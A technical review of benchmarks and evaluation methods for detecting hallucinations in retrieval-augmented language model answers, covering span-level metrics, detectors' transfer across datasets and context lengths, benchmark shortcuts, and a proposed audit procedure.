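In the ultrasound answer from RAGTruth, the annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which has 58 characters. Three detectors that all noticed the error could get very different scores:

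| Text flagged | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "20 and 32 weeks" | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| The marked phrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole sentence | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

Belikova and Rykov examined how much this matters with real annotations, using the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, which keeps each annotator's spans separate. It has 154 answers with about eleven annotators each. Annotators often agreed on roughly where a hallucination was but not on its exact boundaries. In 22% of the pairs of differing annotations, one person's spans lay inside the other's.

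They treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's spans against the other annotators' spans. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or the union, which includes every character that at least one of them had marked.

| Measure | Majority as reference | Union as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
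| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Both columns score the same annotations. The union is wider than the majority, so one person's spans rarely match its boundaries exactly but often fit inside them. This cuts exact-span F1 to a quarter of its value and nearly doubles Span Coverage F1. Even against the majority, a human annotator gets an exact-span F1 of only 0.288, so a detector's low score on this measure may be weak evidence that it missed the errors.

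Span Coverage F1 can be perfect even when a detector flags very little of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov tested this by flagging a single character inside each annotated span, which covered 3.1% of the marked text on average. Span Coverage F1 was 1.000, while character F1 was 0.057. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap when the extent of the error matters.

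Mu-SHROOM's items come without a supplied context, so these figures only help in choosing a metric. Annotators who can compare an answer with a passage might agree more closely on where an error begins and ends. RAGTruth reports 78.8% agreement on spans, but that doesn't show whether they do, because Niu and colleagues don't say how closely two spans had to match to count as agreement.

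## Do detectors keep their scores on longer contexts, other tasks and other datasets?

Detectors' scores usually fall when the data changes, sometimes to chance level. But part of the drop can come from a change in how common hallucinations are or in the labelling rules, rather than from the detector getting worse at its task.

### Longer contexts

Chen and colleagues divided the answers in TRIVIA+ into three groups by context length and calculated F1 for each. Hallucination rates also differ between the groups (40.0%, 36.6% and 27.8% in the whole dataset), so the last row gives the F1 that a detector would get at those rates if it flagged every answer as hallucinated.

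| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Judge with examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
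| Flag everything | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.435 |

The plain judge's lower F1 on long contexts could be due entirely to the lower prevalence of hallucinations in that group. If its recall is 0.82 at every length, as it is on the whole test set, its F1 on short contexts implies a false-positive rate of about 0.32. With those same rates, its F1 at the long group's prevalence would be 0.62, which is what it scored. It is therefore doubtful that Chen and colleagues' conclusion that all detectors "degrade sharply" on long contexts holds for the plain judge.

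The same calculation predicts an F1 of about 0.65 for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B on long contexts and 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude. They scored 0.50 and 0.51, so prevalence alone does not explain their low scores. Mistral's training data included few long contexts, because Chen and colleagues left out the longest items, about half of those over 5,000 characters. The cut-off may also have lowered F1. If both detectors used a single cut-off for the whole test set, and their scores tend to run higher or lower on long contexts, F1 would fall even if they still ranked the answers well. AUROC for each length group would settle this, but Chen and colleagues give only F1.

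The long group is also small. If the test set has the same mix of lengths as the full dataset, only about 55 of its hallucinated answers have long contexts, so differences of 0.05 could be due to chance.

It is even less clear that length itself lowers the scores, because long contexts come from different datasets than short ones. DROP's questions are about single paragraphs, so few of its contexts can exceed 5,000 characters. The hallucination rates also suggest that the sources differ. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and CovidQA together have a rate of 28%, almost the same as the long group, while DROP's is 50%. Comparing short contexts with long ones therefore largely means comparing arithmetic over a paragraph with looking up facts in an encyclopedia page or a medical article. Chen and colleagues report results by length and hallucination rates by source, but don't combine the two. Splitting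 the Natural Questions items by length would be a simple first step toward separating the effect of length from that of the dataset.

Labels may also be less accurate for long contexts, because an annotator who marks a claim as "Not Mentioned" has to be sure that it appears nowhere in the article. Chen and colleagues suspect that long contexts are one reason their individual annotators made so many mistakes.

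ReDeEP, the detector that uses attention and feed-forward layers, can run out of memory on long inputs. It has to store the attention between every pair of tokens, so doubling the input length quadruples the memory this takes. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, Chen and colleagues could not process 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with Llama-2-7B, or 22% with Llama-2-13B. They gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5.

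ReDeEP's AUROC on TRIVIA+ was 0.59 with the smaller model and 0.60 with the larger, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 on RAGTruth. The neutral scores given to unprocessed answers explain only part of the gap. If every comparison involving those answers was at chance, the AUROC on the remaining answers would be roughly 0.63 and 0.66.

### Probes on a new dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues tested transfer directly in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They had models answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with Wikipedia passages, and used Llama-3-70B to judge the answers against SQuAD's reference answers. They then compared detectors trained or tuned on SQuAD with detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth. These are the AUROCs on SQuAD for Llama-2-7B:

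| Detector | Developed on SQuAD | Developed on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | – | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The linear probe and the random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) lost nearly all of their advantage over chance. The linear probe still scored only 0.509 when trained just on RAGTruth's questions, the task most like SQuAD. A linear probe trained on SQuAD did no better on RAGTruth, scoring 0.506 on its questions and 0.448 on all three tasks together. ReDeEP's AUROC is the same in both columns, so its results show only that it hardly works on SQuAD, whatever data is used to tune it.

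The probes may rank answers better than their AUROCs indicate, because these appear to be calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, a problem that also affects the paper's results on single RAGTruth tasks. If SQuAD's activations differ enough from RAGTruth's to put almost every answer on one side of the cut-off, an AUROC calculated this way will be close to 0.5, even if the probe's scores would rank the answers correctly. After training on RAGTruth, SAPLMA flagged practically every SQuAD answer, with a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.261. Its AUROC of 0.552 must come from its scores, because verdicts that flag everything would give 0.5. Those scores rank the answers only slightly better than chance, so a misplaced cut-off can't be the whole explanation for SAPLMA's poor result.

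The label also means different things in the two datasets. In RAGTruth, an answer that is right but adds one unsupported detail counts as hallucinated. In SQuAD, the judge compares a short answer with a reference and may well accept a harmless addition. A probe that had learned RAGTruth's rule perfectly would lose some of its score on SQuAD for that reason alone.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested probes across RAGTruth's own tasks, which share labelling rules. For Llama-2-7B, linear probes averaged 0.58 on the task they were trained on and 0.52 on the other two. The drop is small mainly because the scores were already low. In a few cases, training on a different task worked better than training on the test task. SAPLMA scored 0.65 on business descriptions after training on news summaries, but 0.53 after training on business descriptions. That result may well be due to chance, because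 the test set has only 27 clean descriptions for this model.

ReDeEP needs no training on labels, but researchers do use labelled data to choose its settings. Dubanowska and colleagues tested how far those choices carry over, using Llama-3-8B and the small Dolly benchmark:

| Tested on | Settings chosen on RAGTruth | Settings chosen on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

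With RAGTruth's settings, ReDeEP did no better than chance on Dolly. Dolly's settings seem to work fairly well on RAGTruth, but the rule that flags every business description scores 0.71 to 0.73 there for the same model, so ReDeEP may only have kept its advantage from pooling the tasks. The Dolly results are also imprecise, because the recall of 0.868 comes from catching 33 of only 38 hallucinated answers. Even the 0.622 is only about two standard errors above chance.

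### One probe, six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a broader transfer test in *PARALLAX* with their probe, DRIFT. They trained it on each of six datasets and tested it on all six, using Llama-3.3-70B. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Court cases | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.640** | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
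| MedHallu | 0.489 | **0.401** | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | **0.595** | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Court cases | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | **0.478** | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | **0.437** | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | **0.804** |

The 30 transfers average 0.50, but this isn't good evidence of a complete failure to generalise, because DRIFT also scores poorly here when trained and tested on the same dataset (figures in bold). All six of those scores are lower than in the paper's main results, which give 0.96 for HaluEval and 0.91 for HaluBench, and the average difference is 0.13. In four of the six columns, a probe trained on another dataset even beats the one trained on the dataset itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have set up the transfer test differently, perhaps with less training data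 or a simpler way of fitting the probe, but they don't describe the change. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of DRIFT's usual performance is lost in transfer.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead claim that the table shows probes transferring well within their two groups of datasets (those with both answers in the prompt and those with freely written answers) but not between them. Their example is the 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench, but by their own classification those datasets are in different groups. The averages don't support the claim either, since they are 0.50 both within the groups and between them.

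Some scores on HaluBench are far below the roughly 0.5 expected from a detector with no signal. The probe trained on RAGTruth scores 0.307, so reversing its verdicts would raise its score to 0.693. HaluBench's clean and hallucinated answers evidently differ in some way that is easy to see in the activations, possibly something as simple as length or wording, and a probe trained on another dataset may respond to that difference in either direction. The HaluEval probe's score of 0.725 might have the same cause, in which case it would be weak evidence that the probe recognises hallucinations.

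### Detectors that read the context

Both papers' transfer tests cover only detectors that use a model's internals. They leave out detectors that compare the answer's text with the context, such as LLM judges, entailment models and classifiers like LettuceDetect. The conclusion that hallucination detectors don't generalise therefore applies, so far, only to detectors that use a model's internals.

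A judge that has never been trained on a benchmark can't have learned that benchmark's shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' judge had AUROCs that varied widely across four datasets, from 0.69 to 0.83, but were all well above chance. They also fine-tuned a separate version of Mistral-7B on each of three datasets. These versions would have been ideal for a transfer test, but the paper reports results for each only on its own dataset and suggests cross-dataset testing as future work.

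Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, claim strong generalisation across datasets for a detector that checks an answer's names, numbers and noun phrases against the retrieved passages. It works in four steps:

1. Find the part of the context most relevant to each name, number or phrase.
2. Score the match by shared wording, similarity in meaning, and agreement between numbers.
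3. Repeat the scoring after small changes, such as removing the best-matching passage or stripping punctuation. If the match collapses, the detector treats it as accidental.
4. Use the results to mark unsupported items in training examples, and fine-tune a language model to reproduce those marks.

Such a method is likely to transfer better than a probe, because whether a number occurs in a passage doesn't depend on which dataset the passage came from. But on any dataset, the checks can miss a number that is in the passage but attached to the wrong claim. In RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, the model made this error with the range "20 and 32 weeks", and the wording would match the passage perfectly. The score for numbers is the count of shared numbers divided by the count of distinct numbers in the two texts. It would be 1 if the selected evidence contained only that range, and 2/4 = 0.5 if it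 also included "24 and 30 weeks".

A detector that reads the context can also perform worse on a new dataset because the errors differ in kind. Unlike RAGTruth, TRIVIA+ has far more contradictions than unsupported additions. The detection rates that Chen and colleagues report for each kind of error are consistent with a test set of 197 contradicted answers and 27 whose worst label is "Not Mentioned". The labelling rule exaggerates this imbalance, since an answer with both kinds of error counts as contradicted. Their judge caught 83% of the contradicted answers and 74% of the others. SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model caught 87% and 59%, the only difference too large to explain by chance. If SelfCheckGPT kept those rates on a dataset made up mostly of unsupported additions, it would catch a much smaller share of the hallucinations.

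### Code, tool output and structured documents

Most of these benchmarks use contexts written in ordinary prose. Many language models now work as coding agents, which read source files, run commands and report the results. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a benchmark for this kind of context, with 74,285 new examples:

| Source | Examples | Context |
|---|---|---|
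| Code | 18,524 | Files from software projects |
| Tool output | 11,365 | Test failures, search results, version-control output |
| Research papers | 5,355 | Excerpts from papers on language technology |
| READMEs | 13,803 | Documentation of popular software projects |
| Wikipedia | 25,238 | Articles with headings, tables and lists |

Half of the examples contain hallucinations, all of them planted. For code, Kovács and colleagues started from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs and developers' fixes. They rendered each fix as a coding assistant's answer and had the language model Gemma 4 31B propose small changes to some of the answers. One change put the made-up function name `set_active_device` into an otherwise correct line. A program made each replacement, so the exact position of every error is known. About half of the proposed changes failed automatic checks, for example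 because they contained a giveaway word like "incorrect".

A correct code answer often refers to functions defined elsewhere. If the context left out those definitions, a detector couldn't distinguish a real function from a made-up one. The researchers therefore added definitions from other files in the project, as they stood at the time of the bug, and looked up documentation for outside libraries. They also reviewed the whole code test set and removed 23 examples, leaving 2,015.

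On that test set, detectors got the following F1 for marking the right characters:

- LettuceDetect-large, the team's older classifier for prose, scored 0.17.
- The better of two large language models used as judges without training scored at most 0.22.
- A new detector, fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-2B on the benchmark's training data, scored 0.60.

The older classifier's result is the clearest sign in these studies that a text-based detector can fail on a new kind of context. This may be partly because hallucination is defined differently for code. In a document summary, a detector can treat anything that isn't in the source as a possible hallucination. But a bug fix has to contain new code, so much of a correct answer isn't in the source. Kovács and colleagues judge most contradictions and additions in code against the user's request, and use the project files mainly to check whether functions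 and other names exist. Training on RAGTruth doesn't prepare a classifier for either kind of check.

The judges' score of 0.22 on code may reflect trouble marking exact spans more than an inability to check code. On RAGTruth's prose, GPT-4-turbo also did far worse at marking hallucinated spans than at identifying which answers contained one. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. The code answers average about 1,800 characters, and an error can be a single name. A judge that finds the error but marks the whole line will lose most of its precision.

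The new detector's training and test errors come from the same procedure, so its score of 0.60 isn't evidence of transfer. The test projects were not in its training data, so it can't have memorised their code, but it may have learned what kinds of changes Gemma tends to make. It also does well on RAGTruth, with an F1 of 81.8% for whole answers, but RAGTruth was part of its training data too. A collection of mistakes that coding agents made by themselves would better test whether the detector is ready for use.

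### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

Comparing tasks is difficult when every paper uses different models and prompts. Li and colleagues kept them the same in *OpenHalDet*, which tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets with answers from four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors, averaged over the four models. MIND and PRISM, like SAPLMA, use the model's internal states.

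| Detector | RAGTruth | News summaries | Writing code | Choosing tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Eigenscore | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MIND | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| PRISM | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The detectors' ranking changes with the task. Eigenscore is last on RAGTruth and news summaries but level with SAPLMA on code. Summaries are difficult for all six detectors. Scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. PRISM's AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.80 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 on answers from Qwen3-8B, so its average of 0.68 does not represent either model well.

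Detectors that use a model's internal states aren't necessarily better than those that don't. For Llama-3.2-3B, they average 0.659 over all tasks, compared with 0.665 for detectors that use token probabilities and 0.661 for those that see only text. Individual internal-state detectors range from 0.57 to 0.75. Li and colleagues also found that detectors that need repeated samples take much longer to run but aren't reliably more accurate.

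*OpenHalDet* shows whether a method can work on many tasks when researchers fit it separately to each one. It does not test transfer, because Li and colleagues train the detectors that need training on 60% of each dataset and test them on another 20% of the same dataset. A user can take SAPLMA's 0.89 on tool calls as an estimate of its performance after training on a few hundred labelled tool calls, but not of how a probe trained on RAGTruth would perform on them.

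The code and tool columns in *OpenHalDet* also measure something different from Kovács and colleagues' benchmark. The coding problems are self-contained exercises, and an answer counts as hallucinated if the labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, marks it wrong. The tool dataset tests whether a model calls the right function, whereas Kovács and colleagues test whether an answer reports a tool's output correctly. More importantly for RAG, none of the 16 detectors compares the answer with the supplied context, so the study can't show how judges or entailment models would rank against them.

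In *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA scores from 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth for the four models, which weakens Hussain and Kantarcioglu's case that activations carry almost no signal on that dataset. They measured 0.46 for the same method, but they took the activations from a model that hadn't written the human-labelled answers. In *OpenHalDet*, the activations and the answers come from the same model. If Li and colleagues pooled RAGTruth's three tasks, however, some of SAPLMA's score could come from recognising the business descriptions rather than detecting hallucinations.

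### Answers from older models

RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models. Dolly's come from models of the same generation or older, including Alpaca-7B, Falcon-40B and Claude 2. TRIVIA+ includes an unnamed commercial model from 2024. Papers published in 2026 still rely on answers from these older models. For example, the AUROC of 0.879 that Jia and colleagues give in their introduction is for Llama-2-13B. *OpenHalDet* uses more recent models, but they are small. Kovács and colleagues used a 2026 model to plant errors in code, so their code examples don't show what mistakes such a model makes by itself.

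Hallucinations from newer models could be harder to detect, because these models may make fewer obvious mistakes or write in a style the detector wasn't trained on. A judge much stronger than Mistral-7B may also find Mistral's mistakes easily but miss those of a model as capable as itself.

There is limited evidence that detectors work on answers from models they weren't trained on. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe did well on answers from a model left out of its training data, but the left-out model was always one of the six in RAGTruth.

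*OpenHalDet* provides limited evidence on whether detectors keep their scores on newer models, because its Llama models are from 2024 and its Qwen3 models from 2025. On question answering, three detectors that compare repeated samples (two versions of SelfCheckGPT and a measure of shared wording) average 0.71 for the Llama models and 0.61 for the Qwen3 models. SAPLMA, retrained for each model, hardly changes, at 0.79 and 0.77. The three detectors may score lower because the Qwen3 models repeat their wrong answers more consistently, which would make comparing samples less useful. Their average drops less on RAGTruth, from 0.62 to 0.59. Because the two families also differ in size and training, a much clearer test would compare older and newer models from the same family, on the same prompts and with human labels.

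## How should a benchmark be designed and a detector tested on it?

Four papers give general advice. Chen and colleagues list what a benchmark should contain, Dubanowska and colleagues explain how to test a detector, Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply a set of statistical checks, and Belikova and Rykov describe what a paper should report.

### The published proposals

Chen and colleagues want a benchmark to have seven properties:

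1. natural errors
2. test labels verified by people, with details of how many annotators there were, how expert they were and how often they agreed
3. long contexts, in popular tasks where even experts can't spot errors quickly
4. training labels with realistic mistakes in them
5. both contradictions and unsupported additions
6. answers from several modern models
7. several domains

They treat the first two as essential and say the list may be incomplete. The case for the fourth is the weakest, since imperfect training labels lowered the F1 of their fine-tuned Mistral-7B by only 0.02 to 0.03.

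The list doesn't include a test for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues count RAGTruth as lacking only realistic training noise, yet a rule that flags every business description gets an AUROC of at least 0.71 on it. TRIVIA+ has all seven properties and still contains shortcuts. Its published hallucination rates imply that ranking the answers only by source dataset gives an AUROC of 0.66, and ranking them only by the model that wrote them gives 0.62. ReDeEP scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on the TRIVIA+ test set.

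Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to start from a rigorous definition of hallucination. They then give five guidelines, written mainly for detectors that use a model's internals:

- Compare the detector with simple rules that use features of the training data, such as the task.
- Compare it with a linear probe.
- Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another. This includes detectors that need no training but have adjustable settings.
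- Check that whatever is supposed to track truth obeys the rules of logic.
- See whether the detector can mark the incorrect part of an answer.

They also want results for each task, instead of one figure for a whole dataset.

The guideline about logic comes from earlier work on SAPLMA, whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. If a detector accepts "the restaurant takes reservations", it should reject "the restaurant takes no reservations". When a context is supplied, this test works only for claims that the context supports or contradicts. If a restaurant's record doesn't mention delivery, a good detector should flag both "it delivers" and "it doesn't deliver", because the record supports neither.

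For every AUROC above 0.85, Hussain and Kantarcioglu calculate a 95% confidence interval, run a permutation test, and compare the score with that of TxTemb, their measure of shared wording. They call a result "validated" if the interval lies above 0.80 and the score exceeds TxTemb's by more than 0.05.

All three checks are good ideas, but they need changes. TxTemb requires a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu couldn't calculate it for RAGTruth. Their permutation test shuffles the test labels 30 times and averages the detector's AUROC over the shuffles. Shuffled labels have no connection to the detector's scores, so this average should be close to 0.5 for any detector and can't distinguish a real signal from a shortcut.

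The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. DRIFT's interval on HaluBench runs from 0.889 to 0.938, about the width to expect from 500 test answers. The split described in the paper leaves only 100 test answers, which should make the interval more than twice as wide.

Belikova and Rykov focus on reporting. They want researchers to state, along with a score, where the training labels came from, how they chose the cut-off, and how they combined results for sentences or spans into a verdict on the answer. Few pairs of benchmarks would meet their condition for comparing scores, which is that the definition of hallucination, the unit, the labels, the metric and the mix of items must all be sufficiently similar.

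| | Chen | Dubanowska | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Belikova and Rykov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Required | – | Preferred | Depends on the purpose |
| Human-verified test labels | Required | – | – | – |
| Test for shortcuts | – | Simple rules | Text-only control | – |
| Test on other datasets | Future work | Required | Done, but not one of the checks | Future work |
| Results for each task | – | Required | – | – |
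| Confidence intervals | – | – | Required | – |
| Cut-off and combining rule | – | – | – | Required |

All four papers either run or recommend tests with other datasets, and this is where they come closest to agreeing. None requires re-checking labels when detectors disagree with them, or changing the context to see whether the detector's score changes.

### Aims that conflict

A benchmark can't have every desirable property at once, mostly because human labels are expensive.

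If hallucinations occur naturally in 5% of a system's answers, annotators have to read about 4,000 answers to find 200 that contain one. Filtering the answers first leaves them fewer to read, but the benchmark then lacks whatever the filter removes.

A compromise is to label a sample of the answers the filter flags and a sample of those it doesn't, then weight each labeled answer by the number of answers it represents. Suppose the filter is a detector that flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Annotators read 500 of the flagged answers and find 150 hallucinations, then read 500 of the other 9,000 and find 10. Each flagged answer they read represents 2 answers, and each unflagged one represents 18, so the estimated total is 150 × 2 + 10 × 18 = 480 hallucinations, or 4.8% of all answers.

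The annotators have found 160 hallucinated answers, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 48. But the estimate for the unflagged answers depends on only ten cases, so the true number of hallucinated answers among them could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 330. Weighting can't correct TRIVIA+ in this way, because its builders labelled no answers above their ROUGE cut-off.

**Long contexts and accurate labels.** TRIVIA+ has the longest contexts of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compared, and its annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.46 on items with three independent votes. There are several ways to reduce the problem:

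- *More votes per item.* This costs money, and it doesn't help with errors that everyone overlooks.
- *Highlighted evidence.* Showing annotators the relevant passages saves reading time. However, the highlighting may miss something, and the TRIVIA+ guidelines warn annotators not to rely on it alone.
- *Difficulty ratings.* TRIVIA+'s annotators rated how hard each item was. A builder could report scores separately for easy and hard items, at almost no extra cost.
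- *Padding.* A builder can take short contexts with reliable labels and add unrelated documents. The labels should stay the same, which also separates the effect of length from that of the source. But padded contexts are artificial, and someone has to check that the added documents don't support or contradict the answer.

**Balanced classes and realistic precision.** A classifier learns more easily when half its training examples are hallucinated, but a balanced test set makes precision look far better than it will be in use. The simplest solution is to balance only the training data. The classifier's probabilities will then be too high, but the user can correct them by multiplying the odds by p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence in use. At 5% prevalence, a predicted probability of 50% (odds of 1) is corrected to odds of 0.053, which is a probability of 5%.

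A test set with natural prevalence needs many more labels than a balanced one. With 50 hallucinated answers, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of nearly 0.06. A builder who can't label that many answers can measure recall and the false-positive rate on a balanced test set, and use them to estimate precision at the expected prevalence.

Researchers can compare a new detector with old ones only if the benchmark's test set stays fixed, but the models that produced its answers then become increasingly outdated. Chen and colleagues call the choice of models a "moving target". A builder could keep a fixed core for comparison and each year add answers from newer models to the same prompts. People would need to label each new set of answers, and labelling them with a language model instead risks favouring detectors that resemble that model.

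Li and colleagues designed *OpenHalDet* to cover many tasks. They label only whole answers, because sentences or claims are difficult to define consistently across tasks as different as summarization and coding. The benchmark is useful for comparing detectors across tasks, but it can't show whether a detector finds the hallucinated part of an answer. TRIVIA+ has human labels for each sentence but covers only question answering.

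### An audit for a new dataset

This procedure combines published advice with some additions. Most steps need no new labels, and the last column gives the basis for each step.

| Step | Counts against the benchmark | Counts against the detector | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the data by context | The official training and test sets share contexts | Its score falls once they no longer do | Published |
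| Fit classifiers without the context | They score nearly as well as the best detectors | It adds little to their predictions | Published; combining them with the detector is a suggestion |
| Report results within groups | Simple group rules get high pooled scores | It scores near chance within groups | Published; shuffling labels within groups is a suggestion |
| Change the context | The labels are often wrong even before the change | Its score hardly responds | Suggestion |
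| Hold out models and datasets | Detectors that do well elsewhere all fail on it | It works only on data like its training set | Published |
| Re-check labels | Reviewers often reject the original label | Reviewers usually confirm the label | Published |

#### Split the data by context

All answers based on the same context should go into the same part of the data. Chen and colleagues did this when they divided their training data into training and validation sets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a split that balances the labels but don't mention keeping contexts together.

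RAGTruth has six answers for each context. If a random 80% of the answers go into the training set, almost every test answer will share its context with at least one training answer. A classifier could then learn which passages most models hallucinate on and use this to predict the labels of the test answers.

Confidence intervals should also be computed by resampling whole contexts instead of single answers. Six answers to one confusing passage aren't independent evidence, and treating them as if they were usually makes the interval too narrow.

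#### Fit classifiers without the context

The next step is to find out how well the labels can be predicted without comparing the answer with the context. This takes five classifiers, each with a single input:

- the text of the answer
- the question
- the answer's length
- the task
- the model that wrote the answer

Dubanowska and colleagues provide the precedent for the task, and Seo and colleagues for the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, similarly has three language models answer each item without seeing the question and takes a majority vote. Results from any one model were noisier, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of text classifier here too, since a weak one could miss something that is there.

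*HalluScan* (2026) compares its detectors with three simpler baselines: random scores, a detector that flags everything, and one that always predicts the more common label. These help readers interpret F1 and accuracy, but they can't reveal a shortcut, because each has an expected AUROC of 0.5 whether or not the benchmark contains one.

If the benchmark's errors are planted, an answer-only classifier that scores well has probably found traces of the planting, and the builder should rewrite the answers or drop the benchmark. A high score is harder to interpret when the errors are natural, because long answers do contain more hallucinations and weak models produce more of them. Such a benchmark may still be usable, but every detector has to beat the answer-only classifiers.

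Comparing AUROCs won't show whether the detector and the classifiers get the same answers right, so it is more informative to combine them:

1. Train a logistic regression on the outputs of the five classifiers.
2. Train another that also includes the detector's score.
3. Compare the two on test data.

Suppose the five classifiers together score 0.75 and the detector alone scores 0.76. If combining them gives 0.76, the detector adds almost nothing. If it gives 0.85, the detector catches much that the classifiers miss, even though its own score is only slightly higher than theirs.

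#### Report results within groups

Separate results by task aren't enough if several models wrote the answers. The groups should then be combinations of task and model.

Some of these groups will have very few hallucinated answers, and their separate AUROCs will be unreliable. A weighted average solves part of the problem:

AUROC within groups = Σ hᵍ cᵍ Aᵍ / Σ hᵍ cᵍ

Here hᵍ and cᵍ are the numbers of hallucinated and clean answers in group g, and Aᵍ is the detector's AUROC in that group. If we pair each hallucinated answer with each clean answer in the same group, the result is the share of all these pairs that the detector ranks correctly, so a group with six hallucinated answers has little influence. ReDeEP's average of 0.55 within RAGTruth's tasks was calculated this way.

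The permutation test is more useful when it shuffles labels only within these same groups, because each group then keeps its hallucination rate. The rule that flags business descriptions would still score 0.712 after shuffling within tasks, so the shuffled scores show how much of a score the groups alone can produce. A detector that does more than recognise groups should score higher on the real labels than on nearly all of the shuffled ones. The test needs about 1,000 shuffles, because with 30 the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

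#### Change the context and keep the answer

The most direct way to test whether a detector uses the context is to change the context. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests question-answering models this way. Each question comes with two contexts. One contains the information needed to answer, and the other has the key information minimally altered so that the context is no longer sufficient. A faithful model should answer from the first context and decline to answer from the second.

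The same idea could be used to test detectors, although this is a suggestion and not an established method:

1. Take a set of clean answers and have the detector score each with its own context.
2. Replace each context with one of similar length from another item in the same task, and score the answers again.
3. Return to the original contexts, make a small edit to each so that it no longer supports one of the answer's claims, and score the answers a third time.
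4. Have people confirm that the answers are supported by the original contexts and unsupported by the changed ones.
5. Calculate AUROC separately for each kind of change, counting the original versions as clean and the changed versions as hallucinated.

Every answer now appears once as clean and once as hallucinated. The question, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's length and style are the same both times, so a detector that uses only those features will score exactly 0.5. If a detector does well on the original benchmark but scores about 0.5 here, its original score came from something other than comparing the answer with the context.

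Contexts from other items make an easy test, since a detector can pass by noticing that the answer and the context are about different subjects. The small edits make a harder test, and some of them should turn hallucinated answers into supported ones. For example, editing the passage in RAGTruth's ultrasound item to say that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks would make the answer's claim about the best pictures supported, so the detector's score should fall.

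Edited contexts can contain traces of the editing, just as planted errors do. The benchmark's builder can check for this by running a classifier on the contexts alone. If the classifier can distinguish edited contexts from originals, the builder should also make edits that leave the label unchanged.

A poor result is clear evidence against an LLM judge or an entailment model, because its only task is to compare two texts. It is weaker evidence against detectors that use a model's activations or attention, because these may respond to how the model produced its answer, and the model did not produce this answer from the changed context.

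#### Hold out models and datasets

Deng and colleagues ran a small test of whether detectors transfer between models. They trained SAPLMA and two other detectors on activations from one of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B) and tested them on activations from all three. The detectors did well on the model they were trained on, but were close to chance on the other two.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the detectors had learned shortcuts. The three models' activations have the same number of dimensions, but there is no reason to expect a given dimension to represent the same thing in each. A probe trained on one model would probably fail on another even if it had found a real sign of hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe did work on answers from an unfamiliar model, but the activations it used always came from the same observer model. An audit should therefore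 vary the model that writes the answers separately from the model that supplies the activations.

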